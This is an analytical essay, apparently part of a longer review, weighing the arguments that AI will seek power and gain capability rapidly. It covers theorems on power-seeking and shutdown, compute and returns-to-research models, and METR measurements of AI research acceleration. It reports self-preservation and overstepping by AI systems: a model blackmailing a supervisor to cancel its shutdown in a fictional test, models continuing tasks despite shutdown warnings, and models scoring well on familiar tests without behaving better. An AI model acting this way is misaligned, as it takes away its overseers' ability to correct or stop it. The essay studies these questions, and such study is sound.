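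Suppose the correct score for disempowering humanity is minus one million. An agent that scores it at minus ten has the underweighting fault. Another agent might score it correctly but also give itself one point for each theorem it proves. If it could prove two million theorems by taking over the world's computers, those points would outweigh the penalty, and the agent would have the swamping fault.

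Thorstad argues that ordinary training errors don't clearly lead to either fault. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumors to test its drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it and explained that the point of curing cancer is to save lives. The answer makes Russell's scenario look less likely, but it is weaker evidence about what a model would do with real power, because a model can describe good values without reliably acting on them.

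Whether the reward-seeking version of o3 would seek power depends on the details of its goal. If it aims only for a high score on its current task, it gains little from controlling the world next year, but if it aims for as many high scores as possible, forever, it might value control of its own grading above everything else. The experiments measured how strongly o3 followed the grader, but not how far into the future its interest in scores extended.

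### A theorem about keeping options open

Informal arguments for the power premise have persuaded few skeptics, so some researchers have tried to prove part of it. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to show that the worry doesn't depend on treating machines like people. One of them was Rohin Shah, who had criticized the coherence argument. Their theorem is about a simple mathematical world:

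1. The world has a finite number of states, like the positions in a board game, and each action takes the agent from one state to another.
2. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there.
3. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the agent cares about later rewards. An agent with γ close to 1 is very patient.
4. The agent's options are the different patterns of future visits it could follow from its current state.

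Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to do well under many different reward functions:

power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward available from that state − reward of the state itself)

The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The subtraction leaves out the reward the agent gets for being in its current state, and the fraction keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

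To see why options bring power, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state can expect a reward of 1/2 per step, while an agent that can choose the better of two states and stay there can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

Thorstad explains the theorem with an example from Turner's team. On its first move, an agent can shut down forever, enter a left room or enter a right room, and it can never go back. Each room has an entrance and two further states, A and B. In the right room, the agent can stay in either A or B. In the left room, it can stay in A but has to leave B after one step. The right room therefore allows all the futures the left room does and a few more, while shutdown allows only one.

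Turner and colleagues use the phrase "most reward functions" in a special sense. They take a reward function, consider every way of reassigning its numbers to the states, and count how many of the resulting versions make each action best. They prove that going right is best in at least as many versions as going left, whichever reward function they start with. Shutdown is best in relatively few versions for the same reason, as Thorstad's reward values illustrate.

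| | Shutdown | Start | Left entrance | Left A | Left B | Right entrance | Right A | Right B | Best choice for a patient agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Shut down |
| Shutdown swapped with right B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | Go right |
| Shutdown swapped with left A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Go left |

The original agent prefers to shut down because no other state gives a reward as high as 3. Swapping two rewards is enough to produce an agent that avoids shutdown. There are 1,680 different ways to assign these eight rewards to the eight states. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, shutdown is the single best choice in 321 of them (19%) and ties for best in 149 (9%). In the other 1,210 (72%), the agent does better by staying on.

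The same reasoning applies to larger worlds. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost is stuck in a single final state, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favor survival, including ones that look nothing like the game's real scoring. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But their proofs cover only perfect decision-makers in finite worlds, and they note that developers may be more likely to specify some versions of a reward function than others.

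### Does the theorem predict what AI will do?

Thorstad calls one of his three objections to using this theorem in an argument for doom *premise shifting*. The doom argument needs to show that AI will try to disempower humanity, but the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would explain why people couldn't easily stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try. Power in the theorem's sense is also harmless in itself, since an agent that wants to save whales would be glad to have more of it.

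Supporters can answer that self-protection and conquest are connected, because an AI that wants to stay on has a reason to weaken anyone who could switch it off. But taking control of humanity is only one way to stay on, and it is often dangerous and takes a lot of resources. An AI could also stay on by being useful. The objection succeeds against the theorem as it stands, and supporters still need a separate argument that self-protection leads to conquest.

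Thorstad's *threat durability* objection is that an easy trick might remove the danger. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states that an agent can never leave, where it can move freely but do only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than either room, so most reward functions favor going there by the theorem's way of counting.

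Few people would expect this trick to work on a clever AI, which would see that the states in Dreamland are all much the same and no more useful to it than shutdown. But then supporters can't rely on the number of states to predict what the AI will do, because that number depends on how someone chose to divide up the world. This objection defeats the counting, but it doesn't show that AI will accept shutdown. A robot that wants to fetch coffee can't do it from Dreamland either, so it still has its original reason to stay on.

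His last objection, *motivational inertness*, is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If he values those outcomes at 1 and −100, a person with the numbers swapped would rather rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates more rearrangements that favor crime, but it doesn't make Thorstad more likely to commit one.

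This is the most damaging of his objections because it applies to every attempt to derive a probability from the theorem. The 72% in the example above is a share of rearrangements, not the probability that a real AI would avoid shutdown. To treat it as one, supporters would need to show that training could easily have produced the rearranged values.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to make that connection in 2023. They assumed that training determines how an agent behaves in the situations it encountered during training, and that every reward function consistent with this behavior is equally likely. In a new situation, a reward function that favors shutdown is then no more likely than one that gives the same reward to staying on instead. The chance that the agent chooses shutdown is therefore at most one half, and it falls as the number of alternatives grows.

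In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this leaves out everything a system learns from similar cases. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake just because the situation is new. Modern AI systems also apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases, though imperfectly. The assumption of equal likelihood has the same flaw as the counting argument for bad goals, which would also predict that neural networks can't learn. Supporters can still argue that shutdown and large-scale catastrophe are too unlike anything in training for its lessons to carry over, but Krakovna and Kramár's proof doesn't establish that.

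### When almost any goal favors power

Thorstad's criticisms don't rule out a better formal argument. Tarsney (2025) looks for one in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and finds some truth in instrumental convergence. He considers an agent that maximizes expected utility but whose goals are unknown. Its utility function comes from a random process that favors no outcome over another, excludes no set of goals, and almost never produces an agent indifferent to everything.

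At each choice, the agent decides which set of *lotteries* to make available to itself. A lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, and Tarsney compares four ways to define "wider".

| A gives more power than B if... | Choice of an agent with random goals |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, plus others | More likely to choose A than B |
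| A expands B's set of lotteries in every direction | Almost certain to choose A |
| A would offer every lottery that B does, plus others, if some of the outcomes traded places | At least as likely to choose A as B |
| A would expand B's set in every direction if some of the outcomes traded places | More likely to choose A than B |

Survival usually counts as more power in the simplest sense, because a living agent could get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Money or computing power may expand an agent's options in every direction, so an agent with nearly any goal would have a reason to want them. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition. Tarsney admits that his first two results are elementary, but they also imply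 that an agent may take a risk or give something up to become more powerful, which is less trivial.

The bigger limitation is that real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two, but an example with four shows the idea. Under option A, the agent chooses one outcome to rule out, and the other three each have a probability of 1/3. Under option B, it chooses one outcome to raise to a probability of 1/2, and the other three each have a probability of 1/6.

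| Agent | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and three are worth 1 | 1 | 5/6 | A |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | B |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither option gives more power in general, so we need to know something about what the agent wants to predict which it will choose.

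The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an expected-utility maximizer wants, it could not be better off in any other situation. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, and some agents would accept large risks to get it. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence could be a good guide to the behavior of AI systems that have a real chance of such power. The thesis may predict very little in a world of many competitors, where nobody can hope for such power and seeking power is dangerous.

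Tarsney's argument is most convincing for a sudden takeover, in which one system may have a good chance of controlling everything. When many systems develop steadily alongside one another, each has less to gain from a bid for power and more to lose. Objections to the claim that AI could defeat humanity therefore also weaken the claim that misaligned AI will seek power, because an AI that expects to fail has less reason to try.

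Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI will have random goals, and he leaves open whether developers can give it goals that make power unattractive. He also assumes exact utility maximization, although he doubts the usual arguments for it. An AI might dislike seeking power, as many people do. Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from others. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept anyone's suggestion, all of them have absolute power over the toppings. Conflict is more likely between agents that want different things and won't give way.

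He argues, however, that precise odds hardly matter for deciding whether to worry, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be alarming enough. That is true, but his theorems don't establish that probability. They describe agents with random goals, and developers work hard to make an AI's goals less random.

### Would taking over keep options open?

Gallow's formal work in *Instrumental Divergence* supports part of the case for convergence. Thorstad reports Gallow's finding that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But disempowering humans could close some of an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with. A bias toward keeping options also differs from a bias toward making them as secure as possible, just as someone might keep a house in case they want to live there again without surrounding it with a private army.

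How reassuring this is depends on what the AI needs from people. An AI that wants lively trading partners or new human art has a reason to leave people free. An AI that can replace human workers with copies of itself loses much less by removing them. People who might switch it off could also threaten more options than they provide. Gallow concludes more broadly that we can't show AI will seek power in a troubling way without substantive assumptions about what it wants. Tarsney's result about absolute power is a partial exception, but it applies only when such power is within reach.

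### Asking an AI to shut down

Thornley, who defended incomplete preferences against the coherence argument, studied the conflict more directly in a 2024 theorem about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, press it, or try to stop anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed. Most agents can probably achieve more by staying on, so many seem likely to resist shutdown.

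Thorstad objects that the theorem ignores how a request can change what an agent prefers. His dog likes to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but it drops them when he asks because it then prefers to. An AI could likewise prefer to stay on until someone asks it to shut down, and then prefer to shut down.

A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose an agent scores shutdown at 0, a successful project at 10 and a catastrophe at −500. If it thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the expected value of continuing is

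0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9

so it continues. An urgent request to stop might raise its estimate to 10%. The expected value of continuing is then

0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 500 = −41

and the agent shuts down willingly. But if it scores the catastrophe at 0 instead of −500, the expected value after the request is still 9, and it carries on. Thorstad's reply therefore works for an AI that cares enough about human interests and has some respect for human judgment. It gives no protection against one with the underweighting fault, and he says that supporters who expect such an AI need to defend that assumption separately.

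Developers might avoid the problem by building agents that don't care how long they stay on. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) used an idea of Thornley's to train such agents in small grid worlds. The agents have preferences only between futures of the same length, so they have no reason to lengthen or shorten their own existence. They learned to collect coins efficiently in the time they had, and to choose almost evenly among the available lengths. This gives Thornley a simple working example of a capable agent with incomplete preferences, though an agent in a grid world is far from an economically useful AI.

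Thorstad thinks the method sacrifices too much performance. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins on the board, while a fully neutral one presses it only half the time. The loss can grow without limit as the game adds coins that the agent can reach only in the longer run. Companies may not accept that loss unless they believe the danger is real, so evidence from current models is especially important.

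### Tests of resistance and blackmail

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025 with the release of Claude 4. The researchers gave the model fictional company emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's account, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major provider it tested showed some willingness to do serious harm, such as blackmail or corporate espionage. Anthropic attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning rather than confusion, but at the time it knew of no such case outside experiments.

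Thorstad examines another study in more detail because he considers it the most comprehensive test of resistance to shutdown. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 leading models a series of math problems. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

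These rates are less alarming than they look, because the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and had given them no reason to think shutdown mattered more. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they made clear that shutdown should happen even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when they put shutdown ahead of every other instruction.

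Researchers at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. This is strong evidence against a simple survival instinct, since a model trying to preserve itself should have resisted *more* given that information. In this test, the models seem to have misjudged which instruction mattered most, or put too much weight on finishing the task.

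That explanation is only partly reassuring, because instrumental convergence doesn't require a survival instinct. A system that resists shutdown to finish its work closely resembles the coffee robot. Even a 2% failure rate would be serious in widely used systems. But clear instructions removed most of the resistance, which we wouldn't expect from the robot's reasoning alone. The instructions seem to have changed what the models were trying to do.

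Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer catastrophic resistance from the study. Nothing in it would have caused significant harm, it covered a single task, most of the persistent resistance came from one of the 13 models, and clearer instructions removed the effect. He thinks the results for the other 12 models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. That reading is too favorable for o3 and GPT-5, which resisted at very high rates until told not to. His point about harm is sound, but it applies to almost any safe experiment.

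More recent models do better on the published scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage tests to see whether a new prompting method would reduce harmful behavior. The models clearly refused the espionage under either prompting method. In the blackmail scenario they refused or hedged, and many of the hedged answers appear to be refusals cut off by a length limit. There was too little harmful behavior to show whether the method helped, and the researchers concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

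These refusals could mean that companies have fixed the underlying problem, or that the models have learned how to behave in a famous test. Kutasov and colleagues found with Claude that training on dilemmas resembling a test can improve the score without improving behavior more broadly. Good behavior on a published scenario is therefore weaker evidence than good behavior on a new one.

Artificial scenarios can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. A story in which a model happens to find compromising emails just before its shutdown may prompt it to play the villain, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The attacks and cover-ups that Lindsey reported avoid this problem because they happened in real use. They show that AI can act against people's wishes outside the laboratory, but they are not evidence that it seeks lasting power.

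Tests so far support goal pursuit only on a small scale. Models sometimes protect their ability to finish a task, even against their operators. Evidence of catastrophic goal pursuit might be a model that gathers access or money its task doesn't require, does so across unrelated jobs, and continues after clear instructions to stop. If capable models consistently passed up such opportunities in realistic tests that they didn't recognize as tests, critics would have evidence that the power-seeking premise is false, rather than only unproven.

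## Objections to the claim of rapid capability gains

An AI has little reason to seek power if it expects to fail, so the power premise depends partly on how capable AI becomes. How quickly AI gains those capabilities is a separate question. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2150, after a long series of small improvements, accepts the capability premise but rejects the speed claim.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

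Pinker mainly objects that supporters of the capability premise have a crude idea of intelligence. He argues that they treat it as a quantity of power that increases from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

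Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that an ordinary comparison of intelligence is enough. He argues that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass humans. He also cites evidence that mental abilities are correlated. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the shared factor *g*. Researchers have found similar correlations in rats and in comparisons between species of primates and birds. Among AI models, the best translators are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without training specifically for those skills.

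The pattern among AI models is weaker evidence than it looks. Newer models have had more computing power, data and training than older ones, so their abilities would rise together even if those abilities were largely unrelated, as a child's height and vocabulary do.

Current AI is also uneven in the way Pinker describes. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked leading models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue.

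But the capability premise doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity. A collection of separate skills that bring power would be enough, so Pinker's objection undercuts one conception of superintelligence but doesn't refute the premise. His point about observation and experiment is more useful to critics, because experiments take time, but it challenges only the claim about speed.

AI might also reach superintelligence by running many copies of a human-level model. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report from June 2026, considers the case where models never get past the human level but computing power keeps growing. As the Chinese outlet 新智元 explains in *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a thousand copies that multiplied tenfold every year would become a hundred million in five years. If they shared what they learned and thought a hundred times as fast as people, the group would count as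 a superintelligence. However, copies share weaknesses as well as strengths, so if one model can't design a useful test, a hundred million copies of it may not be able to either.

### Predictions that progress will stall

Critics have often expected AI to stop improving soon. In 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker first doubted that AI would get much more intelligent, according to Alexander. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed when asked how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would solve such problems, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 solved them easily. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". In 2026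 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for generations.

In each of these predictions, the critic found something that current models did badly and inferred that the next ones would do it badly too. A list of failures can't show where progress will end, because it looks much the same whether the limit is one year away or fifty.

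Alexander accepts that progress will level off eventually, but argues that nobody has a good argument for placing the limit at the human level or any other particular level. To rebut the capability premise, a critic would have to name a limit, such as the supply of electricity or training data, and show that it would halt progress before AI can outperform the best humans at research, persuasion and strategy. Nobody has done this convincingly, and the models have already passed most people in several of these fields.

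Forecasts of very fast progress can fail too. In his November reply to Alexander, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) observed that 2027, which *AI 2027* gave as the most likely year, was only about six weeks away.

### A simple model of an intelligence explosion

The claim of rapid capability gains usually rests on the idea of an intelligence explosion. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict AI able to do AI research could compress many years of progress into months. A very simple model can show what that prediction depends on.

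Suppose that AI does all the research on AI software and that the number of computer chips stays the same. "Software quality" here means how much research the AI can do on those chips in a given time, so each time quality doubles, research goes twice as fast. On the other hand, the easy ideas go first, and each further doubling takes more research. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Then

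time for one doubling ÷ time for the doubling before it = 2^(1/r − 1)

To double software quality, the total amount of research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the previous one. But the AI doing the research works twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

The ratio is about 0.71 if r is 2, exactly 1 if r is 1, and 2 if r is 0.5. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

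| Doubling | Months at r = 2 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd | 4.2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3rd | 3.0 | 6 | 24 |
| 4th | 2.1 | 6 | 48 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 6 | 96 |
| Total for five | 16.9 | 30 | 186 |

Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take about 20 months if r is 2, five years if r is 1, and more than 500 years if r is 0.5. At r = 2 the formula implies infinitely many doublings in less than 21 months, which is impossible, so some limit would have to end the explosion before then.

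Nobody knows the value of r. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers all three columns of the table.

The model also leaves out several limits on progress. AI needs chips for experiments as well as for thinking, new models take weeks or months to train, and people may have to do some of the work for years. The value of r probably falls as software approaches its physical limits. Even software that is a thousand times more efficient may be only somewhat better at persuading a general or designing a vaccine.

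Most of these omissions make the model's predicted progress too fast, but one makes it too slow. The model begins after AI has taken over the research, and the changeover itself could suddenly speed up research. Suppose r is only 0.5 but automation makes research ten times as fast at the start. The first doubling then takes 0.6 months instead of 6, and five doublings take 18.6 months, almost the same as at r = 2. Showing that r is below 1 therefore rules out an explosion that feeds itself indefinitely, but progress could still come in a burst too fast for governments and safety researchers to keep up with.

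### Falling returns to research

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is the most careful philosophical case against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argues that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence would be so unusual that anyone predicting it needs strong evidence, and that several known facts make it less likely. One is that good ideas become harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another is that a process with several necessary steps can go only as fast as its slowest step. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling has added a roughly constant number of rating points.

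The model already includes falling returns to research, so its result depends on how fast they fall. Over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, the number of researchers doubled a little more than four times while chip density doubled about twenty times, or roughly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. If chips had been able to do their own research at a speed proportional to their density, r would have been about 5 and progress would have exploded. AI software may have a much lower r, but this standard example of ideas getting harder to find doesn't show that r is below 1.

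The chess example depends on how one measures performance. In the Elo rating system, every 400 points a player gains over an opponent multiplies the ratio of the player's expected score to the opponent's by ten, so steady growth in points means exponential growth in that ratio. It is hard to say whether points or ratios better represent "intelligence", so the example is weak evidence for either side.

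The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He agrees that AI is already helping to improve AI, and he expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. But he thinks that companies need exponentially more resources to maintain the current pace, and that better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

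If Naam is right, an intelligence explosion is unlikely soon. But his estimate depends on data about how much AI was contributing by September 2026, when he saw no sign of acceleration. Less than six weeks later, METR published evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. Naam says that he could be wrong and that the question needs better data.

### Can AI researchers make up for scarce chips?

AI systems that do research still have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. A company can copy such a system in seconds, but building chip factories and power stations takes years. How much this slows an intelligence explosion depends on how much the systems can reduce the need for experiments by thinking more, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

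Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. A low value means that labor is a poor replacement for compute. Assuming that labor and compute are equally important at the start, a standard formula for research output is

output = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of labor times compute. The table shows the effect of increasing labor a hundredfold while compute stays the same.

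| Elasticity (σ) | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 times, and never more than 2 however much labor is added |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | About 30 times |

How much limited compute would constrain an intelligence explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is 0.5, a company with a billion AI researchers would hardly outpace one with a few thousand and the same compute, whereas if it is 2, limited compute would slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it.

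In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggested that labor can replace compute quite easily. A second model, which accounted for the need to run experiments close to the size of the largest AI systems, suggested that labor can hardly replace compute at all. The data cover too few companies and years to decide between the two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumed the middle value of 1 for simplicity.

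AI labor also costs money and uses chips. The OpenAI researchers who use coding agents most run up bills of $23,000 a day, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A chip running an agent also can't run an experiment. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to be slower than the growth in code and experiments suggests. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company wrote in September that AI research has many possible bottlenecks. It also announced there that it had built an automated "research intern" that can finish well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

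The compute objection is probably the best one against a very fast intelligence explosion, but its strength depends on a number that nobody has measured well. It doesn't count against the capability premise, because companies can keep adding chips.

### Would one project pull far ahead?

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI could make growth much faster but doubts that one project would capture that growth. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, he argued that a small team's AI would be unlikely to go from obscurity to outperforming the rest of the world combined, because most innovation comes from small improvements by many organizations, which copy, buy and adapt one another's tools. On this view, a system that cuts itself off from this exchange loses more than it gains, and one project could get far ahead only if a single insight were worth more than everything everyone else was learning.

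AI development since then has mostly fit Hanson's view. Several companies have models of similar ability, which they built through a huge number of improvements to data, chips and training. But the leading companies now keep many of their best methods secret and use their strongest models internally before release, so improvements may spread more slowly than before.

How much a lead matters also depends on how fast software improves. When software quality doubles every six months, a six-month lead makes a company's software twice as good as its rival's. In the r = 2 case, a rival six months behind has finished only a little more than two doublings when the leader finishes its fifth, so the leader's software is about seven times as good. Hanson's objection is therefore weaker if there is an intelligence explosion.

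Broad growth could also be fast. Hanson has suggested, based on the history of farming and industry, that machine intelligence might lead the world economy to double every week to every month, compared with about every 15 years now. His argument is an objection to a sudden takeover by one system, but a world economy that doubled every month would still leave people very little time to correct mistakes, whoever owned the machines.

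### Evidence from Anthropic

These arguments depend heavily on unknown quantities, so measurements of how AI is affecting AI research are especially valuable. The most detailed come from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

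| Estimate | Current pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Scores on Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

METR's best guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, raised the alternative explanation that the company simply used more computing power, and also suggested that it might tune its models to its own benchmarks. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR's researchers are confident that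 growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence comes mainly from tasks with clear answers, where AI improves fastest.

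The data that METR could publish help address one doubt about whether progress has sped up, because they show Anthropic's unreleased models continuing the faster trend. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump with the arrival of Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

If the finding is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in three steps:

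1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software alone has to supply the acceleration. For example, if software used to provide 60% of progress, it has to improve about 2.7 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Better software comes from labor and experiments. With an elasticity of 1 and no extra compute for experiments, doubling research output takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
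3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labor needed to maintain the new pace keeps rising. Cotra guesses that it is now about ten times what people alone would provide.

Anthropic's employees have informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's guess, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. METR's Kwa (2026) calculates that eight times as much code of equal quality would still imply that researchers get more than twice as much done, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

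If the elasticity is 0.5, extra labor could at most double research output, which is only just enough for the lower end of Cotra's range. Anthropic's pace is therefore some evidence against very tight limits from compute, if METR is right about what caused it.

However, the doubled pace could be a one-time jump from giving every researcher a powerful assistant. An intelligence explosion requires the pace to keep rising, and a comparison of two periods can't show that it will. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam and Thorstad dispute that it will compound, and data from 2027 should help settle the question. If the time per doubling keeps shrinking while compute grows at its usual rate, their objection will be very hard to maintain.

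### Longer tasks and messier ones

METR also tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The length of software tasks that leading models succeed at half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019, and Williams estimates that it has doubled every three to four months since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks.

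The older version had become very imprecise. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's limit at about 12 hours, up from about five hours for the previous model two and a half months earlier. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

Real work is harder than these tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal records from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated task length is 33 times what he calculates from OpenAI's records and 41 times what he calculates from Google's, and he finds that the gap is growing. This is strong evidence against forecasts, including the timetable in *AI 2027*, that treat a benchmark as a direct measure of what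 AI can do in a laboratory.

OpenAI's records still show fast improvement. The company published them in November in a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

| Time a person would need | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
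| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at a given success rate at least doubled in seven months. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. If the weakest skills are also necessary, they could slow the whole process, as Thorstad's point about slow steps suggests.

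### Google's steady progress

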